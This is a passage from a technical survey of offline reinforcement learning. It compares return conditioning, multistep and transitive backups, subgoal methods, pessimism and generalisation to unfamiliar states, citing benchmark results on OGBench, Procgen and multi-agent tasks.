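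In the better branch, a run earns k points by taking k correct steps in a row, which has a probability that shrinks like 0.1^k. In the worse branch, k points take 2k correct steps, so the probability shrinks like 0.5^(2k), or 0.25^k. Modest returns therefore come mostly from the worse branch, and each extra point in the requested return multiplies the odds in favour of that branch by 2.5. Only returns above H/2, where H is the number of steps, require the better branch. The probability that a recorded run earns that much is at most 10^(−H/2). With 20 steps, fewer than one trajectory in ten billion would train the policy to take the right first action.

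Cloning only the best runs has the same weakness, because the share of runs worth keeping can also shrink exponentially as tasks get longer. Dynamic programming needs only a record of the step that gives a reward of 1. That step leads back to the same state, so backups can reuse it repeatedly.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested this problem with neural networks. A point wandered across a plane, drifting towards the top right, and the goal was a region in the centre. In one version, a larger ring around the goal carried a penalty, so most runs that reached the goal still had a negative return. Return-conditioned policies never learned to earn a positive return. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, they did well, though implicit Q-learning still did better. Outcome conditioning can therefore work on a long task if the returns of ordinary runs show which behaviour is better.

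### Errors that pass through every backup

Dynamic programming avoids the exponential growth in theory. In the guarantee that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use for comparison, the loss from imperfectly fitted values grows with the square of the number of steps. That is much slower, but it could still ruin a policy over thousands of steps.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data solves the problem. They chose four of the hardest OGBench tasks: moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving button puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. Their datasets ranged from a million recorded steps, a standard size, to a billion. To make the tasks easier to learn, they replaced camera images with exact positions and removed test goals that might require generalising to unfamiliar situations. They also checked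 that the standard methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data generated by the same script.

Goal-conditioned cloning, implicit Q-learning, contrastive learning and SAC+BC (a value-based method with a cloning penalty) are the four standard methods, and none of them solved all four tasks. All four methods failed completely on the task with eight cubes, and on the other tasks performance often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Park and colleagues also enlarged SAC+BC's networks by up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often stalled again or fell.

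Cloning and contrastive learning don't use backups, so backup errors can't explain their failures. Park and colleagues suggest a second cause, which is that a policy for distant goals is hard to fit even when the values are perfect, because the right action can depend on the layout of the whole task.

To study backup errors alone, they built a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained one DQN with one-step backups and another with backups that added up the rewards of 64 steps before using an estimate. As the lock got longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster. Both versions fitted their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the truth, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. A low training error therefore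 doesn't guarantee accurate values. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

Multistep backups greatly improved SAC+BC on many of the robot tasks without changing its network. A different set of tasks benefited from splitting the policy into one part that picks a nearby subgoal and another that chooses actions to reach it. With this split, even behavioural cloning sometimes succeeded with eight cubes.

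Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of backups and the policy's task. It clones the subgoals and actions in the data, samples several subgoals, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. The backups take no maximum, so the values describe the recorded behaviour, and SHARSA explicitly optimises only when it chooses between subgoals. SHARSA and a variant of it were the only methods to achieve meaningful success on all four tasks, though they did not master every task.

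Multistep backups can go wrong because they assume that the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal over each short stretch. In the three records, a two-step backup from S gives the same result as Monte Carlo learning, so the policy wrongly chooses a2. Longer backups reduce accumulated error but can miss places where two trajectories should be joined.

### Joining halves

Multistep backups shorten the chain only by a constant factor. With 50-step backups, a 1,000-step task still needs 20 in a row. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, instead build each long estimate from two shorter ones. They define the value of reaching a goal d steps away as γ^d, so adding two distances means multiplying two values. The triangle inequality then becomes

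V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) · V(w, g)

for any waypoint w, and the ideal update sets V(s, g) to the largest such product. Two one-step estimates make a two-step estimate, two of those make a four-step estimate, and so on. Since 2^10 is 1,024, ten levels are enough for 1,000 steps, whereas one-step backups need 1,000. The horizon generalisation theorem uses the same doubling to describe a policy, while Transitive RL uses it to train values.

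A maximum over all possible waypoints would select those whose value the network overestimates. Transitive RL therefore replaces the maximum with an expectile and considers only waypoints that lie between s and g on the same recorded run. Using random waypoints from elsewhere in the data made the results much worse. Transitive RL also gives short stretches more weight in training, because the estimates for long stretches depend on them.

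The restriction on waypoints also limits which runs the method can join. In the earlier walkers example, if the 20-step route to the lake never crosses the bridge, a table trained this way would miss the 7-step route. Transitive RL still favours the best waypoints along recorded routes, but joining separate runs depends on how the network generalises.

*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (September 2026) identifies another weakness in Transitive RL, which picks its waypoints at random. As a result, the number of levels grows logarithmically with the task's length on average but linearly in the worst case. Training also follows no fixed order, so an estimate for a long distance may depend on estimates for shorter distances that are still wrong.

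The paper's method, DCRL, repeatedly splits each stretch at its midpoint until only single steps remain. It trains on the shortest stretches first and works up to the longest. Each update multiplies the values of the two halves without taking a maximum, so this part of the method learns only how long the recorded routes are. DCRL maximises only in a separate multistep backup, which links different runs using goals from anywhere in the dataset and an expectile that favours shorter routes.

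The order of training mattered much more than the exact midpoint. In the giant humanoid maze, DCRL succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 92% with random splits and 18% when it trained the longest stretches first. The better worst-case number of levels probably contributed little to the improvement there. On ten standard environments, DCRL averaged 68%, compared with 62% when it maximised over waypoints, 45% without the links between runs and 39% without the recursive training.

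The table gives success rates in percent. The four-cube dataset has 100 million steps and the others have a billion.

| Task | Cloning | One-step backups | Multistep backups | Monte Carlo | SHARSA | Transitive RL | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 3 | 78 | 79 | 42 | 79 | 93 |
| 20-button puzzle | 0 | 19 | 92 | 47 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| 24-button puzzle | 0 | 13 | 53 | 37 | 55 | 51 | 87 |
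| Four cubes | 1 | 20 | 21 | 1 | 74 | 0 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 |

Cloning and one-step backups suffer most on these tasks. Transitive RL roughly matches multistep backups on the maze and the puzzles without requiring anyone to choose the number of steps, which is useful offline, where a designer can't try out different settings. DCRL lacks this advantage because the length of its linking backups has to suit the task. With backups of one or five steps, it did worse than a version of Transitive RL with the same backups.

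Task length doesn't explain every result in the table. SHARSA is far ahead on the cube tasks, which take fewer steps than the giant maze, so the cube tasks must be difficult for some other reason. Transitive RL and DCRL assume a deterministic environment and work only on goal-reaching tasks.

### Long jumps with a quasimetric

Zheng and colleagues (November 2025) combine multistep backups with a quasimetric network. Their method, MQE, takes a recorded state and action, picks a waypoint w that came k steps later in the same run, and trains

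exp(−d((s, a), g)) towards γ^k · exp(−d(w, g))

The jump length k is random. In most experiments, one jump in five covers a single step and the rest average up to 20 steps.

In MQE, as in Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), action invariance and the triangle inequality act like a maximum over actions. But the length of each jump reflects the recorded behaviour, even if a quicker route existed. Zheng and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee than Myers and colleagues did for TMD. With a table of values and data on every action, MQE's policy is at least as good as the recorded behaviour, but it may not be optimal. MQE relies on the geometry of the network to join short runs into a long route.

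MQE needed both long and short jumps. When trained on short runs of a humanoid in the giant maze, MQE succeeded 26.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% for TMD, the best earlier method tested. It succeeded 1.7% of the time with only 50-step jumps and never with only one-step jumps. Zheng and colleagues also tested the four-legged robot in a larger maze they built, which can take 4,000 steps to cross. After training on runs of only 4 metres, MQE reached 27.6% of the goals there, and no other method reached more than 0.5%.

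The next test used a real robot arm, which had to move up to four objects in a row, although each recording showed only one object being moved. The table gives successes out of 15 attempts. TRA is an imitation method that learns similar representations for states and their later goals, and it does not favour better actions.

| Objects to move | MQE | Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning | TRA | Goal-conditioned cloning |
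|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TRA did slightly better than implicit Q-learning with two and three objects, which suggests that a good representation can matter as much as value estimates on this kind of task. MQE did best throughout, but its success rate also fell quickly as objects were added. If it had an independent 80% chance of moving each object, it would move all four in about 6 of 15 attempts, but it did so in only 2. With so few attempts, the rate of decline is uncertain.

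### Choosing how far to look ahead

In the three records, a one-step backup from S is better than a two-step one, but elsewhere a longer backup may be safer. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, let the learner choose. Their method, VAST, first learns a function G(s, w, k) that predicts the reward collected while going from state s to state w in k steps. It then updates values with

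V(s) ← max over k and w of [ G(s, w, k) + γ^k · V(w) ]

At S, the maximum selects the one-step backup, which gives the correct value of 15.

In practice, a generative model proposes pairs of k and w, favouring those with high estimated value, and an expectile replaces the maximum. To act, the program generates a subgoal, samples several actions that lead towards it, and takes the one with the highest Q. VAST therefore maximises over more things than the other methods, and it relies on G and the generative model to give sensible results for combinations the data doesn't contain. Maximising over w also treats every reachable state as one the agent can choose. If the agent can reach w only by luck, the value will be too high, as with the teleporters.

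On 30 standard OGBench tasks with rewards, VAST averaged a 64% success rate, compared with 59% for the next best method. On 20 harder tasks it averaged 12%, compared with 7%, and with four cubes it succeeded only 1% of the time. The evidence that its adaptive horizon helps is also indirect. The rival methods with multistep backups always used a five-step horizon, while VAST usually did best on manipulation tasks with a maximum horizon of 10 to 50 steps. Some of its advantage may therefore come from using a longer horizon rather than an adaptive one.

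### One label for a whole run

Many datasets of long tasks record only a final score, so the learner doesn't know which steps earned it. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse how much harder this makes learning. If the score is a sum of hidden step rewards, possibly with noise, the learner can look for step rewards whose totals match the scores, then use them to estimate values. Their algorithm estimates values cautiously, keeping them low where the data leaves them uncertain.

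When the data doesn't show the reward for each step, the number of trajectories the method needs grows like H⁴/ε², where H is the length of the task and ε is the acceptable shortfall in return. This assumes good coverage and model classes that can represent the rewards and their backups. With per-step rewards, the known lower limit grows like H³/ε², so doubling the length of the task multiplies the requirement by 16 instead of 8. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of H, even when the task involves no randomness. The requirement grows with length in the same way if people only say which of two runs is better.

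A learner given only whole-run scores can therefore estimate the step rewards from mediocre runs and use backups to combine the best steps, so it doesn't have to rely on whole runs that went well.

This is no longer true in general if a run counts as a success only when every step is right. Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices between two buttons, and the data comes from people pressing at random. About one run in a million opens it, and a learner can tell almost nothing from the failures about which choices were wrong. Ren and Xie prove that on such tasks any offline learner may need a number of trajectories that grows like 2^H, where H is the number of steps, even though each correct action appears in half the runs. For 20 steps, getting within 1/8 of the best possible success rate can take more than 260,000 trajectories. If the data marked each choice as right or wrong, a single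 run would be enough to learn the whole correct sequence.

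## What happens in situations the data does not cover?

Most guarantees for offline learning assume that the data covers the states a good policy visits. This assumption is less likely to hold for a policy that improves on the behaviour in its data, because acting differently leads to different states.

A clone's own small errors can also take it into states the data does not cover. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why such errors build up. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 1% of familiar states, and its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states, where it gets every step wrong. Over 100 steps, it makes about 37 mistakes on average. If it could also train in the states it reaches and keep its error rate at 1%, it would average one. Even if every recorded action is optimal, the tutorial's bound on the error grows with the square of the task's length offline,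 but only in proportion to the length when the learner can collect data itself.

The data can lack an action, a state or a whole task. For example, a robot might learn to put mugs on a shelf from recordings in which people always held the mug by its handle. Gripping the rim would be an unrecorded action in a familiar state. If the mug slipped and rolled under the shelf, where no recording shows one, the robot would be in an unfamiliar state. Stacking bowls in another kitchen would be an unfamiliar task, with a new layout, new objects and a new goal. Stitching involves a milder form of unfamiliar task, in which a familiar state and a familiar goal are paired for the first time.

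Pessimistic values and cloning penalties deal mainly with unrecorded actions. They make the robot less likely to grip the rim, but they don't give it a way to get the mug out from under the shelf.

### Values, policies and unfamiliar states

Researchers usually blamed poor value estimates when offline reinforcement learning did worse than imitation learning. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans et al., 2024) tested two other explanations, that the policy makes poor use of good values and that it does badly in unfamiliar states.

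They first trained value functions without involving a policy, then used each one to train policies in different ways, a stage called policy extraction. They could see which stage limited performance by varying the amount of data for each separately, in over 15,000 training runs across eight environments.

How the policy was extracted from the learned values often mattered more than how the values were learned. DDPG+BC, a close relative of TD3+BC, did about as well as advantage-weighted regression or better in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with data from a program that explored without a goal, DDPG+BC scored 191 and advantage-weighted regression scored 99, using the same values. Advantage-weighted regression can only reweight recorded actions, whereas DDPG+BC can choose a better action nearby that is not in the data.

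The main exception was a large maze where a four-legged robot got a reward only at the goal. Implicit Q-learning's values gave scores of 12 to 24, depending on the extraction method, while values that described only the recorded behaviour always gave 0.

To study unfamiliar states, Park and colleagues measured how far the policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: those used for training, recorded states held out from training, and those the policy reached by itself. They then let agents trained with implicit Q-learning continue learning by trial and error on six tasks. In many cases, the error fell only in the states the policy reached by itself, and the error in those states was also the best predictor of performance.

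Park and colleagues go somewhat beyond the evidence when they conclude that offline methods may already learn nearly the best possible policy in recorded states. An error that stays flat shows that new experience didn't change the policy much in those states, which could also happen if the algorithm had stopped improving there. They acknowledge that the measure can also mislead when several actions are equally good.

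They advise choosing data that covers more states over data with better actions. On two tasks, adding noise to an expert's actions generally improved the trained policy, because the expert then visited more states.

### What later work changed

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, described generalisation to unfamiliar states as the main bottleneck for offline methods. But value estimates matter more on long tasks than this suggests. Shorter chains of backups helped greatly in the billion-step experiments, which excluded test goals that might require generalisation.

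The advice about policy extraction has changed more. The 2024 study had already tried improving actions while the policy was running, by nudging each one in the direction that raises its estimated value:

a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s, a)

This helped on many of the eight tasks tested. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy by plain cloning and improves its actions only while it runs. *QPILOTS* (2026) also steers a policy's actions as it runs. In robot experiments with repeated rounds of data collection, *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) found that sampling several actions and choosing the one with the highest value worked much better than training the policy to maximise value.

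*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on 30 OGBench tasks. Plain cloning succeeded about 14% of the time, and a policy trained with implicit Q-learning 48%. Using implicit Q-learning's values to choose among several actions proposed by the clone raised success to 68%. Even values from ordinary Q-learning, with no added pessimism, gave about 61%, probably because the clone seldom proposes actions far from the data.

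Most of the gain seems to come from comparing actions when acting, rather than from keeping values out of the policy's training. On a button puzzle, the value-trained policy's success rose from 32% to 72% when it could choose among several of its own actions. The clone reached 78% in the same way, but the difference between 72% and 78% is within the spread between runs.

Sampling more proposals can help or hurt. On a task with two cubes, success was 5% with one proposal, 77% with four and 62% with 32. A larger sample is more likely to include a strange action whose value the network overestimates. The method also can't choose an action that the clone never proposes, so it usually can't find good actions that aren't in the data.

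### When caution blocks a good action

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) uses two slot machines to show the drawback of caution. The data contains only plays of the first machine, which pays 1 with probability 1/2. Several models trained on this data make similar predictions for the first machine but different ones for the second. A common form of pessimism subtracts λ times the spread of these predictions from each machine's estimated reward.

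Suppose the models' average estimate is 0.6 for the second machine, with a disagreement of 0.3, and 0.5 for the first, with a disagreement of 0.03. The first machine then scores higher whenever λ is above 0.37. The second machine's true payout doesn't enter the calculation, so the penalty would make the policy avoid that machine whether it paid less than the first or as much as 0.9.

Ni and colleagues instead train a policy with memory to do well on average across all the models. During its 100 plays, the policy tries the second machine briefly and then settles on whichever pays more. It loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if it is much better. But the policy must be able to make mistakes and learn from them while it acts, which may not be acceptable in a hospital or a car.

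The full method, NEUBAY, was among the best on 10 of 18 datasets with either low-quality behaviour or moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with better behaviour and narrow coverage. On one of those 15, for a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. Across 12 walking and running datasets, a mild penalty barely changed the average score, while a strong one lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. The researchers tuned two settings for each dataset using the real environment, which a strictly offline learner could not do.

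### The structure of pessimism

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer argue in *Generalization in offline RL* (July 2026) that the amount of pessimism matters less than whether the pessimism follows the structure of the task. They use a simulated arm with two joints. In training, the shoulder is at one of four points spaced a quarter-turn apart on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. In the test, the shoulder can be anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so the true values stay the same.

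The researchers trained networks directly on two sets of made-up pessimistic values. One set had the same pattern at all four shoulder positions, and the other broke this symmetry. The table shows average returns, where 1 is the best possible.

| Largest underestimate of a value | Symmetric, new positions | Asymmetric, new positions | Asymmetric, training positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
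| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The last row overstates the difference in generalisation, because the asymmetric network had also failed to learn the training positions. In the row above, which is a fairer comparison, both networks were perfect in training but scored 0.99 and 0.68 at new positions. The amount of pessimism still mattered when the structure was wrong, since the asymmetric network's scores fell steadily as pessimism increased.

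Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that, for extremely wide networks, symmetric pessimism of any size can allow optimal behaviour in the test. The proof requires the best action to keep a clear enough lead over the others in training. The slot-machine example doesn't meet this condition, because the penalty pushes the better machine below the worse one.

In real offline learning, the pattern of pessimism depends on which situations the data covers. The researchers therefore trained implicit Q-learning on data from one shoulder position, with and without copies of that data rotated by quarter-turns. With mixed-quality data, the average return at new positions was 0.34 without the copies and 0.68 with them. It reached 0.96 when training also penalised the policy for responding differently to a scene and its rotated copy. However, the designer has to know the symmetry in advance, and the evidence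 comes from one small task.

### New levels and new tasks

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You et al., 2024) compared methods on Procgen, 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. The agents trained on a million steps from 200 levels of each game, then played 100 new levels. Behavioural cloning beat Decision Transformer and three value-based methods, including conservative and implicit Q-learning, even when half the data came from a policy half as good as the expert. But when agents trained and tested on the same single level, value-based methods matched or beat cloning on most games with mixed data.

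Cloning also performed best on the training levels, so its advantage wasn't only better generalisation. With mixed data, every method's performance dropped by a similar amount from training to new levels. The value-based methods apparently struggled to learn many levels at once. Decision Transformer's trouble with new levels is also hard to attribute to outcome conditioning, because a transformer trained by cloning had similar trouble.

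In August 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still recommended cloning as the first baseline for any offline study. But Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report a different outcome for teams of agents. They trained the same type of network with each of three objectives, then tested it on tasks with new layouts or team sizes. A score of 1 equals the performance of the program that generated the data for that task.

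| Environment | Cloning | Conservative Q-learning | Oryx (value-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robots | 0.415 | 0.620 | 0.587 |
| Foraging | 0.797 | 0.562 | 0.803 |
| Connecting points on a grid | 0.775 | 0.668 | 0.852 |
| Combat | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 |

A value-based method has the highest score in every row, but the leads in foraging and combat are too small to mean much. Neither value-based method beats cloning in every row. The earlier finding that cloning generalises best therefore doesn't always hold, though cloning remains competitive. The 2026 study doesn't test outcome conditioning.

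Hidaoui and colleagues think the results differ because Mediratta and colleagues used only expert data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier study also tested mixed data. But its mixture came from two policies, while the newer datasets contain a program's behaviour from throughout its training. The newer study also changed how the networks learn values so that tasks with different reward scales would interfere less.

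In both studies, the variety of the training data mattered more than the amount. With the number of steps fixed, training on more Procgen levels improved every method's results on new levels, while ten times more steps from the same levels barely helped. In the team tasks, adding training tasks also helped much more than adding steps.

### Knowing what to prefer and knowing what is true

Hidaoui and colleagues prove a bound that helps separate the effect of the objective from the effect of coverage:

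shortfall on a new task ≤ ε + 2 · L · d

Here ε is the largest shortfall on any training task, d is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, and L limits how quickly a policy's return can change with that distance. The factor of 2 appears because the returns of both the learned policy and the new task's best policy can change by up to Ld between the two tasks. An optimality term can reduce ε, which stays large for a policy cloned from mediocre data however much data there is, but it does not change d. The bound also assumes that similar tasks have similar returns, which may be false if, for example, two tasks differ only in whether one door is locked.

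This supports the claim that a learner can use an optimality term to decide what to prefer, but not to find out what is true in an unseen state. Maximising over wrong values can make matters worse, as with the unrecorded action b3. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, show that rewards may not determine what an agent prefers either. They rewarded agents for reaching an object such as a red cross, so "go to red things" and "go to crosses" earned the same reward in training, much as two reward functions can fit the same ranking. They then put the agents in mazes with two other objects. The agents chose consistently, and shape usually influenced their choices more than colour. Agents retrained on a second goal kept some attraction to the first.

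Generalisation without an optimality term has a different weakness, which is that nothing in the cloning objective favours better actions in unfamiliar states. Park and colleagues gave a goal-conditioned clone the robot's position in two formats that contained the same information. The errors in recorded states were nearly identical, but the success rates were very different because one format led to better actions in unfamiliar states.

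In new situations, a clone tends to repeat its demonstrators' habits, so its errors aren't necessarily random. Those habits are often sensible, which may be why cloning did well on new game levels. But a clone will repeat a shared bad habit just as readily, and it can't distinguish good habits from bad ones.

Value estimates can make that distinction only if they remain roughly right in the new situation. They often remain so when the environment is the same as in the data. In the OGBench experiments, using values to choose among a cloned policy's proposals raised success from 14% to 68%. The benefit is less reliable on new tasks. The best value-based method scored about 0.2 higher than cloning in the warehouse, where the data varied most in quality, but only about 0.01 higher in foraging and combat.
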